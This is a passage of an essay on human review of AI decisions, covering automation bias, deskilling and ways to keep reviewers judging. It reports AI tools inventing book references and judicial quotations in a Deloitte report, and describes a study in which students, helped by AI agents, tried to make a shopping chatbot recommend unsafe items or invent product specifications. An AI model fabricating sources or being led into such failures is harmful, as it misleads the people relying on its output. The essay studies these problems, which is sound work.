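Citations can make a wrong answer look even better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, and could change their minds. When a doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, doctors who thought none of the sources supported CORA kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8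 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions on which a source seemed to support a wrong answer may also have been harder.

Time pressure may keep reviewers from using their own judgement. An officer who reviews two hundred refusals in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. The evidence for this effect is unclear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, suggests that it may depend on the task.

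High volume and rare errors both make reviewers' work harder. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it adopts AI, while its review team stays the same size. The team must then review a smaller share of the decisions or spend less time on each. If the AI is usually right, reviewers also see few errors, and people are bad at noticing rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures for a certain kind of object missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

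Reviewers may also fear blame for overruling the machine. If an officer approves an applicant whom the system refused, and the borrower defaults, the lender will know who approved the loan. But if she upholds a wrong refusal, probably nobody will find out. An officer who wants to protect herself will therefore uphold refusals. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have tested it less than the other causes.

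Concern about reputation can also make people distrust AI too much. In an experiment described in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had reason to worry about how others saw them followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, but the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time.

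### Auditing an AI with AI help

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students, most of whom had never assessed an AI system before, to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend something unsafe or invent a product's specifications. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half worked alone first. One agent suggested messages to send to the chatbot. Another, the Detector, flagged possible failures in the conversation, giving each a category and a level of risk. The third drafted the report. The students could ignore the suggestions, dismiss the flags and rewrite the draft.

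With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of messages. They also tried more strategies, 3.3 each instead of 2.5. Even the messages they wrote themselves succeeded more often when the agents were available. Some students said the suggestions had given them ideas they would not have had. A few noticed that they had started to write like the agent.

The students did much less of their own thinking once they had to judge what they had found. The Detector flagged a failure after 275 of 310 messages. The students recorded the same category as the Detector for 96% of these failures and the same severity for 81%. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to reason with, such as a suggested message,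 from help that does part of the reasoning for them. They conclude that the second kind can displace the judgement it is meant to support.

High agreement doesn't prove that the Detector displaced the students' judgement, because the Detector may have been right. No independent expert judged the conversations, so nobody knows how often it was. The students also decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted session they had the Detector's opinion available when they did. They rated 43% of the chatbot's replies as high or critical risk in that session, compared with 14% when they worked alone, perhaps because they found more failures or perhaps because they just called more things failures. But they counted only 51 attacks as successful, compared with the 275 flags, so they may have discounted many of the flags or counted only the failures they had been aiming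 for. Students with 12 minutes in a classroom also had little reason to polish a report. A lender's busy officers may have little reason to either, so the unedited drafts are still a warning to lenders.

### Experiments on human oversight

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to read defendants' files and make decisions about pretrial release. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He argued that the policies make matters worse, because promising human oversight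 helps governments justify using flawed algorithms.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested oversight on 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The bankers chose one loan applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The bankers earned more if they picked people who had repaid more. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire.

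One group decided alone. A second had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels higher overall than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice, so the researchers call this behaviour algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias.

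Although participants often ignored the AI's recommendations, these still affected whom they discriminated against. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove their bias over nationality, and participants also overrode it in ways that matched their own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

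Participants in this experiment had little to use their judgement on, since they knew only six facts about each applicant. In interviews afterwards, some said that their value lay in understanding a person's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. But the 13 professionals who took part saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A compliance officer with that attitude might notice that the twelve-month rule had produced a bad refusal and uphold the refusal anyway.

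A larger experiment shows which errors reviewers miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors among them. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what to count, even though the screen showed a summary of those rules.

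Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who had not understood the rules.

A program could have caught most of the easier errors. The harder ones needed only determining judgement, since participants already had the rules. If people apply rules badly, we have little reason to expect them to notice when a rule is mistaken. But the participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on a typical figure, and an accountant would presumably do better.

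A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who thought well of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer rejections, but their accuracy did not fall, because some of the rejections they avoided would have been wrong. A lender that makes its officers justify in writing every refusal they overturn might also see fewer overturned refusals, and would need to check whether the officers were becoming more careful or avoiding paperwork.

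### Experienced auditors and AI advice

Professional auditors can be sceptical of the wrong thing, even though scepticism is part of their job. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which highly experienced auditors assessed a company's estimate of what an asset was worth. The estimate depended on a discount rate, which converts future income into a value today. Management had proposed an aggressively low rate, which made the asset look more valuable than it was.

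A valuation specialist always warned the auditors that management's rate was aggressive. The researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Beforehand, they asked each auditor to write about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. Most auditors' weakest skills were data analytics and IT.

Auditors who had been thinking about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who had been thinking about their strongest skills did not. Peecher and colleagues infer that the first group were protecting themselves. Firms keep telling auditors that digital skills are what matter now, so advice based on AI reminds them that their own expertise may be losing its value.

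In this experiment, the auditors who discounted the AI's warning were more willing to accept management's flattering figure. Their doubt about the AI may seem like professional scepticism, but the evidence gave them more reason to doubt the client than the AI.

However, the advice was always good, so the experiment can't show whether confident auditors are better judges of AI advice or just more willing to take it. In a second experiment, auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than a neutral group did, which would be a fault if the advice were wrong.

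### A report that passed review

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte had to check the system's code against the law and government policy. A refused applicant might want a similar assessment of the lender's automated decision system. The report came out in July 2025.

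A welfare academic noticed that some of the report's references did not exist. They included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written neither, and the report cited one of them on five pages. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised version also removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge.

Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Australian Department of Finance has released, that its team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Everyone on the team had been trained in the responsible use of AI, including the need to check all outputs against the sources. People reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

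The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587, and Deloitte agreed. The department said that Deloitte had blamed poor transcription when it apologised and had not mentioned AI. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations, and a department spokesperson confirmed in Accounting Times that the recommendations were unchanged.

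Checking whether a book exists is routine, and a program with access to a library catalogue could have done it. The reviewers may have failed because a well-formatted reference looks as though somebody has already checked it. They were evidently able to find such errors, since Deloitte found more when it rechecked the report after a journalist's enquiry. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state of Western Australia asked Deloitte for its money back over another AI-aided report, which contained false references and wrong sums.

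### When review adds errors

Even a conscientious reviewer can leave a lender with more mistakes than it started with. Suppose the lender's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 12 of the 20, which is better than most people in Beck and colleagues' experiment did on the hard errors. But she also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29. Together with the 8 errors she missed, that leaves about 37 wrong decisions.

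In general, let $e$ be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of right decisions that she wrongly overturns. Out of $N$ decisions she removes $Nec$ errors and adds $N(1-e)f$. Review breaks even when these are equal:

$$f = c \times \frac{e}{1-e}$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $e = 0.02$, the limit is 0.6 × 0.02/0.98, or about 1.2%, so she must overturn fewer than 12 of the 980 right decisions to reduce the total number of errors. Her limit would be 15% if the system got 20% of its decisions wrong, but only 0.3% if it got 0.5% wrong. So as a system improves, its reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it, although they get fewer chances to learn what its errors look like.

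The formula counts all errors as equally bad. Her review is still worth having if each error she catches would have done more than about two and a half times as much harm as each one she adds. The formula also assumes that somebody knows which decisions were right, but for many refusals nobody does.

Human reviewers can make an AI's results worse. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. After seeing CORA's answers, the doctors were right in 31 of those 92 cases but wrong in 67 of the 644 that CORA had got right. The AI helped them a great deal, reducing their errors from 215 to 128, but CORA alone made only 92. To break even with CORA, the doctors could have rejected about 5% of its right answers, but they rejected about 10%. *AI Consilium* (2026) also describes randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 in which AI helped doctors, but doctors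 with AI did not reliably do better than AI alone.

A lender may try to find out whether its officers are reviewing properly by measuring how often they agree with the system. The figure is almost useless on its own, as these four reviewers of the same 1,000 decisions show:

| Reviewer | Decisions overturned | Errors caught | Errors added | Agreement with the system | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
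| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Overturns 20 at random | 20 | about 0 | about 20 | 98% | about 39 |
| Catches 12, wrongly overturns 3% | 41 | 12 | 29 | 96% | 37 |
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 |

A reviewer with a 98% agreement rate could be perfect or could have never opened a file. The officer who approves everything has an even higher agreement rate, and her final decisions are 98% correct because the system's were. On paper, she looks more accurate than the officer who reads every file and catches 12 errors. To tell these reviewers apart, the lender needs to see how they handle decisions it already knows to be right or wrong.

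### Whether working conditions are to blame

Defenders of human assessors can reply that these experiments tested people under bad conditions and so reveal little about what they are capable of. There is evidence for this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined 13 studies of automation bias. Nine found it, but five of these used online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing a task from their own work showed much weaker automation bias or none. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticises most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks. Deloitte's staff found more of the false references once they had a reason to look.

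Working conditions don't explain everything, though. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were answering questions in their own field. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were paid for choosing well and still ignored advice that would have earned them more. The auditors in Peecher and colleagues' study had plenty of experience, but a threat to their self-regard distorted their judgement. The federal judges who applied the correct law only 52% of the time had 50 minutes for a single case. More time would not stop an officer from favouring applicants like herself, or make her willing to contradict her employer.

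Premise 5 is that people who are given the task do exercise judgement. Even if the reply is correct, it supports only the weaker claim that they can if their employer lets them. An applicant would then gain little from a law that gave her a human reviewer but did not specify how long the reviewer must spend on her file or whether the reviewer may overrule the system without harming their own career.

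The same reply applies to machines. The AI tools that missed most of the concerns about instruction files reviewed each change once, and perhaps nobody had asked them to look for pointless rules. If people should be assessed at their best, so should machine evaluators. But a lender has to compare the two as it would use them. Unless it will pay for something better, that means comparing an officer who has 72 seconds for each file with a model that has a hastily written prompt.

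Better conditions for human reviewers are expensive. If a proper review of a refusal takes 20 minutes, an officer can do 12 in a morning, and the lender needs about 17 officers to review 200 in the same time. Few lenders would pay for that, so most would send only some of the refusals to a person. If a machine chooses which ones, the officers can use their judgement only on those refusals, which may not include that of the woman who moved to a better-paid job.

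## What happens to judgement when routine checks are automated

A lender that paid for twenty-minute reviews would still need officers who could judge a file well. Premise 6 is that people keep this ability when machines take over the routine checks. The premise is false if people acquire or keep the ability by doing those checks.

A junior compliance officer who spends a year checking employment dates uses little judgement, but she reads thousands of files. She learns how long people usually stay in a job, why they tend to leave, and what an application looks like when the applicant has invented an employer. Later she notices an odd file because she has seen so many ordinary ones. The consultant Craig Stirk applies this argument to accountants in ICAEW's *How technology can impede judgement* (2026). If software always flags anomalies, juniors may never develop the sensitivity that comes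 from scanning whole statements themselves, and if it suggests a category for every item, they meet fewer borderline cases. Experienced people need practice too, because knowledge fades and because rules and borrowers change.

### Forgetting, never learning and no longer trying

Automation could damage judgement in three ways. An experienced officer may forget how to assess a file without help. A new officer may never learn. Or an officer may still have the ability but stop using it, because the machine usually finds the problem first. Only the first two are strictly deskilling, but an officer who has stopped trying will miss the same errors, so a test of performance may not reveal which has happened. The remedies differ. Someone who has stopped trying can start again right away if she has a reason to. Someone who has forgotten needs practice. Someone who never learned needs a teacher, but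 fewer colleagues will know enough to teach her.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about people who supervise automated industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people to do the tasks the designers could not automate. Operators have to take over when the machine fails. By then they have had little practice, and the situation is probably abnormal, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. Audit firms may now depend on their partners in the same way, since the partners who review an AI's work learned to audit by doing that work themselves.

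In 1998, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton made a similar argument about professionals, the theory of technology dominance. According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic's summary in *AI Use in Auditing*, people rely more on a decision aid when the task is complex, when they are familiar with the aid, and when it approaches the problem as they would, and less when they know the task well. Reliance then leads to deskilling. If the theory is right, novices rely on the aid most and so learn least, which gives them more reason to rely on it.

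### An accounting firm that forgot how to do its work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm in northern Europe where this seems to have happened. Its accountants managed records of clients' buildings, machinery and vehicles. They calculated depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over several years. Tax law and accounting rules gave different figures, and the accountants had to track the difference from year to year.

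In 2008 the firm bought software that did all of this and filled in the tax forms, and it worked extremely well. In 2015 its managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify their IT, without realising how much the accountants depended on it. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because the old software had always done it and some accountants did not know it needed doing. When a director asked one of them where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant replied that they came from the software's report. The firm had to bring in consultants from the company that made the software.

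The interviews contain examples of all three losses. One accountant, who had been at the firm for 15 years and had once known the work well, was no longer sure how to do it. Two others had arrived at about the same time as the software and never learned the finer points. One of them often stopped listening during training because the software already handled the rules. The accountants had also stopped using abilities they probably still had. They sent reports to the tax agency without examining them, and when the agency asked questions, one of them pasted in the answers the software suggested.

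Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a vicious circle. Software makes a hard task easy. Because nothing goes wrong, people pay less attention to what it is doing, stop keeping up with the law and stop checking the results. As they lose skill, they find the task harder to do without the software and rely on it more. Their managers see good results and have no reason to insist on training. This firm had asked one accountant to follow changes in the rules and teach the others, but that accountant left soon after the managers dropped the software. The accountants could also see how the software had reached its figures, but they rarely looked.

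They did recover. They studied the law, attended compulsory training and wrote manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

This evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before and after. They mostly lost knowledge of rules, which is a smaller loss than no longer being able to see when a rule gives the wrong result. The loss did no visible harm for seven years because the software was right. A firm can reasonably let its staff forget a skill that a machine has made obsolete. But a compliance officer who must judge whether the lender's system is right cannot rely on the system for the answer, so for her the loss would matter even while the system was running.

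### Looking for polyps without help

Researchers have measured the effect more directly in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

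In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors doing nearly twice as many examinations may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

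It is also puzzling that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it. AI raised detection in most earlier trials, so something else, such as haste or a change in the patients, may have lowered detection in the second period, both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance, which was the basis for comparison. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

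*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the effect in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

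| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still switching between examinations with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone. This would make sense if the doctors had kept their ability but were looking less carefully, and it is hard to believe that they forgot 28 years of experience in three months. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

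However, the Norwegian study could have missed a moderate loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Evidence from training is also limited. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six doctors and found that those who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it.

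A doctor looking for polyps is more like an auditor scanning for anomalies than an assessor deciding whether a refusal was right. The doctor can also send a polyp to a laboratory to find out what it was. A compliance officer gets no such report on a refusal, so if she became less attentive to the files the machine had not checked, she might take much longer than the doctor to notice.

### Learning with an assistant

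The Polish doctors learned their skills long before they had AI. To find out whether AI stops people from learning in the first place, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, which published the study, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and those without it 67%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether people can tell that code is wrong and why, a skill they would also need to check code written by AI.

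InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the experiment establishes only the average effect of having AI. The developers chose how to use it, and the ones who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn, so their higher scores don't show that AI does no harm when people use it to ask questions.

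Several other experiments from 2026 had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, researchers gave 354 people fraction problems, and those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work without it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports that 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, and remembering a line of code is not the same as knowing how to program. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles to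 begin with.

Not every trial found harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, which put their average member ahead of about 61% of the group without access. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. These people also chose how to use the assistant, so the difference between them may have other causes, but the trial does show that access to AI can help people learn.

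An audit tool that reads a client's contracts and lists the risky ones leaves a junior auditor little to ask about, so the less encouraging results probably apply better to such a tool. But these experiments lasted hours or weeks, while auditors train for years. All their tasks had right answers, and none measured whether people became worse at deciding cases that the rules leave open.

### What auditors say about their own judgement

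Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about AI in auditing, including seven audit partners. Most of them knew about deskilling and thought their firms could manage it. The firms used AI for narrow tasks, generally did not make it compulsory, and taught junior auditors about the technology. One partner thought the skills that juniors need for repetitive tasks "can become obsolete in future and won't impact". Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed no loss of competence, but they warn that it may appear as the tools become more powerful.

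People who run audit firms have an interest in saying that the risk is under control. Their reassurance is also out of date, because it depended on AI having a small role. EY now uses AI agents in every phase of its audits, and KPMG's agents have carried out an entire audit.

The same partner also described a dilemma. Auditors and AI tools both need experience of the manual work. A tool that handles only a small part of the audit will not get enough of that experience to become properly sceptical, but if the firm gives the tool work that involves a lot of judgement, the auditors will lose the experience.

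Seethamraju and Hecimovic also cite older studies of simpler audit software. In one, by Poh Sun Seow, novices who relied on a decision aid found fewer weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who had to explore on their own. In another, by Carlin Dowling and Stewart Leech, junior auditors felt they were better auditors because the system made their tasks so easy. If that feeling is common, a firm can't rely on its juniors' own accounts to find out whether they are learning.

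More recent research also relies mostly on what accountants say. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) commissioned *Shaping the Profession* (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026), a study of generative AI at a medium-sized UK accounting firm. It drew on a survey of more than 200 accounting professionals, 50 interviews and four detailed case studies. According to ICAS (2026), 72% of the professionals worried that AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. The most common use, at 53%, was writing emails and editing text, so many may not yet have handed over the work that trains judgement. Herman (2026), in *AI in accountancy How to mitigate the risks*, lists weaker training for junior staff and a loss of professional scepticism among the dangers the research identified. Accountants' opinions about AI can't establish the claim in ICAS's headline announcing the results,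 that AI "can't replace human judgement".

*Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, in Accounting Today, describes a survey by Caseware, which sells audit software. In the survey, 88% of auditors agreed at least slightly that AI risks undermining professional judgement, and 53% said that it can improve audit quality. Auditors were also generally willing to let first-year staff use AI for administrative support, gathering and summarising information, reviewing data and detecting patterns, probably because mistakes in these tasks seem less dangerous. This may matter more than the 88% figure, because Stirk thinks juniors learn what normal accounts look like from work like scanning data for patterns.

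In Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, a developer of audit software asks who will acquire the judgement to sign an audit opinion if young accountants only supervise machines. The developer recommends AI that keeps auditors involved at every step, but may have a commercial interest in this advice, since audit firms might buy such a product.

### The case for automating the routine work

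Auditors once added up columns of figures by hand. Calculators and spreadsheets ended that, and few people today would refuse to hire an auditor for being slow at adding by hand, because her judgement does not depend on it. Perhaps it does not depend on matching invoices to payments either, and auditors will spend the time they save on harder questions.

Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues published the best-known evidence on results in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (2022). They used more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest audit firms to identify which firms employed AI specialists. When a firm's investment in AI rose by one standard deviation, its clients were about 5% less likely to have to correct their published accounts. After several years, firms that invested more employed fewer accountants.

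This is a good reason to doubt that automation quickly ruins audits. But the data come from before audit firms adopted language models, when the people reviewing the AI's work had mostly learned to audit by hand. If Bainbridge was right, the firms were relying on skills that their smaller intakes would not replace. Audit quality might not visibly decline for a decade or more, when those recruits reached the age at which auditors become partners. ICAEW's *Are businesses expecting too much of AI?* (2026) reports new pressure on accountants and auditors to start cutting junior roles.

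It is also unclear what people do with the time they save. In the ICAS study, 74% of the professionals said AI made their tasks faster, but only 22% said it had substantially increased how much work they got through. Some of the others may have spent the time thinking harder about each case, or just checking the AI's output. At the firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied, the accountants moved on to other tasks rather than using the time to understand what the software was doing.

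Automation could also give trainees more experience of difficult cases. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people a week, and 20 of those refusals are unusual enough to need careful thought. A trainee who reads 100 refusals at random each week will see about two of the unusual ones. If a machine chooses her 100 files and includes 16 of the 20, she could see about as many hard cases in one year as she would in eight years of reading at random.

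However, she would never see the four cases that the machine missed each week. If it kept missing the same kind of case, 50 weeks of random reading would have shown her about 20 examples, while the machine's selection would show her none. She would become very good at the cases the machine flags as difficult, but get no practice at the ones it misses, which are where the lender most needs a person.

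### Which experience judgement needs

Judgement may depend more on thinking about a task than on doing it by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

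An officer who thought about each file while a machine checked the dates might therefore keep her judgement, but one who approved two hundred refusals in a morning probably would not. Flying differs from assessing, though, because an aircraft has a definite position that a pilot can be wrong about.

Some parts of an assessor's work probably depend on routine practice more than others. An officer who has never read ordinary files may fail to recognise an invented employer. But she doesn't need that practice to understand why somebody might leave a steady job for a better-paid one, because she may have learned this from her own life or her friends. On that point, a new officer could judge the refused applicant's case as well as a colleague with twenty years' experience.

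She might even be better. The loan officers who required a husband's signature had learned from plenty of practice that the requirement was normal. Somebody new to the job might have asked what it was for. Doing routine checks helps people notice when a case departs from the usual pattern, but it may also make them less likely to question the pattern. None of these studies tested whether people who have spent years applying a policy are more or less likely to see that it is wrong.

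## Ways to keep reviewers judging

Deloitte had trained everyone on its Australian team to check AI output, and false references still got into the report. A lender that wants its officers to judge refusals must therefore change how they work as well as what it tells them. Most of the changes researchers and consultants propose take extra time, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

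### Answering before the machine does

The simplest change is for an officer to write down her own verdict before she sees the system's, so that she doesn't just adjust the answer in front of her. The lender would have to mix approved applications in with the refused ones, or she would know the system's answer as soon as the file reached her. Cooke (2026), in *The silent cost of AI efficiency*, similarly recommends that a manager at an accounting firm say what answer she expects, and why, before approving an AI's tax analysis. Cooke thinks a manager who can't do this isn't really reviewing anything, but doesn't report a test of the idea.

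Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick response and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose, and notes that people often find the most effective ones frustrating. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these functions reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's answer do. However, three of them failed in a study where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

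An officer who isn't sure of her first answer may still switch to the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study of only 27 people, examines 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 36% when they had the most.

Answering first can also make people miss good advice. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI, 82% when they consulted it after forming their own opinion, and 85% when they consulted it first. The last two overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who consulted the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so these clinicians had little to gain from rejecting its advice.

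The lender would still have a reason to ask for the officer's answer before she sees the system's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. A written first answer gives the lender a second opinion that the system did not influence, and a record of when the officer changed her mind. She can't write one in 72 seconds, though, so she would need something like the twenty-minute review.

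### Evidence without a verdict

Most decision tools recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes an alternative called Evaluative AI. The tool narrows down the options, the person chooses which to explore, and the tool gives evidence for and against each. Miller's example is a doctor examining a skin lesion that could be one of seven conditions. The tool highlights three, and when the doctor selects one, it lists the lesion's colour as evidence for that condition and its itchiness as evidence against. The doctor then makes the diagnosis. The aim is to stop people from fixating on one answer, which can happen even when a tool delays its recommendation.

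Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly a fact *x* supports a possible answer *h*:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 20% of borrowers who repay have been in their job for less than a year, compared with 40% of those who default. A short time in the job then has a weight of log(0.2/0.4), or −0.69, which counts against repayment. Suppose also that 12% of those who repay, but only 6% of those who default, have just left a steady job for a better-paid one, which gives that fact a weight of +0.69. If the tool adds the two weights, as Le and colleagues' version would, the evidence about the refused applicant looks evenly balanced. But everyone who has just moved to a better job has also been in it for a short time, so the tool has counted the short time twice. The correct total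 is +0.69, which favours the applicant. An officer could easily miss this error. Even with the correct total, the officer would learn only whether the applicant was likely to repay, which is one part of whether the refusal was right.

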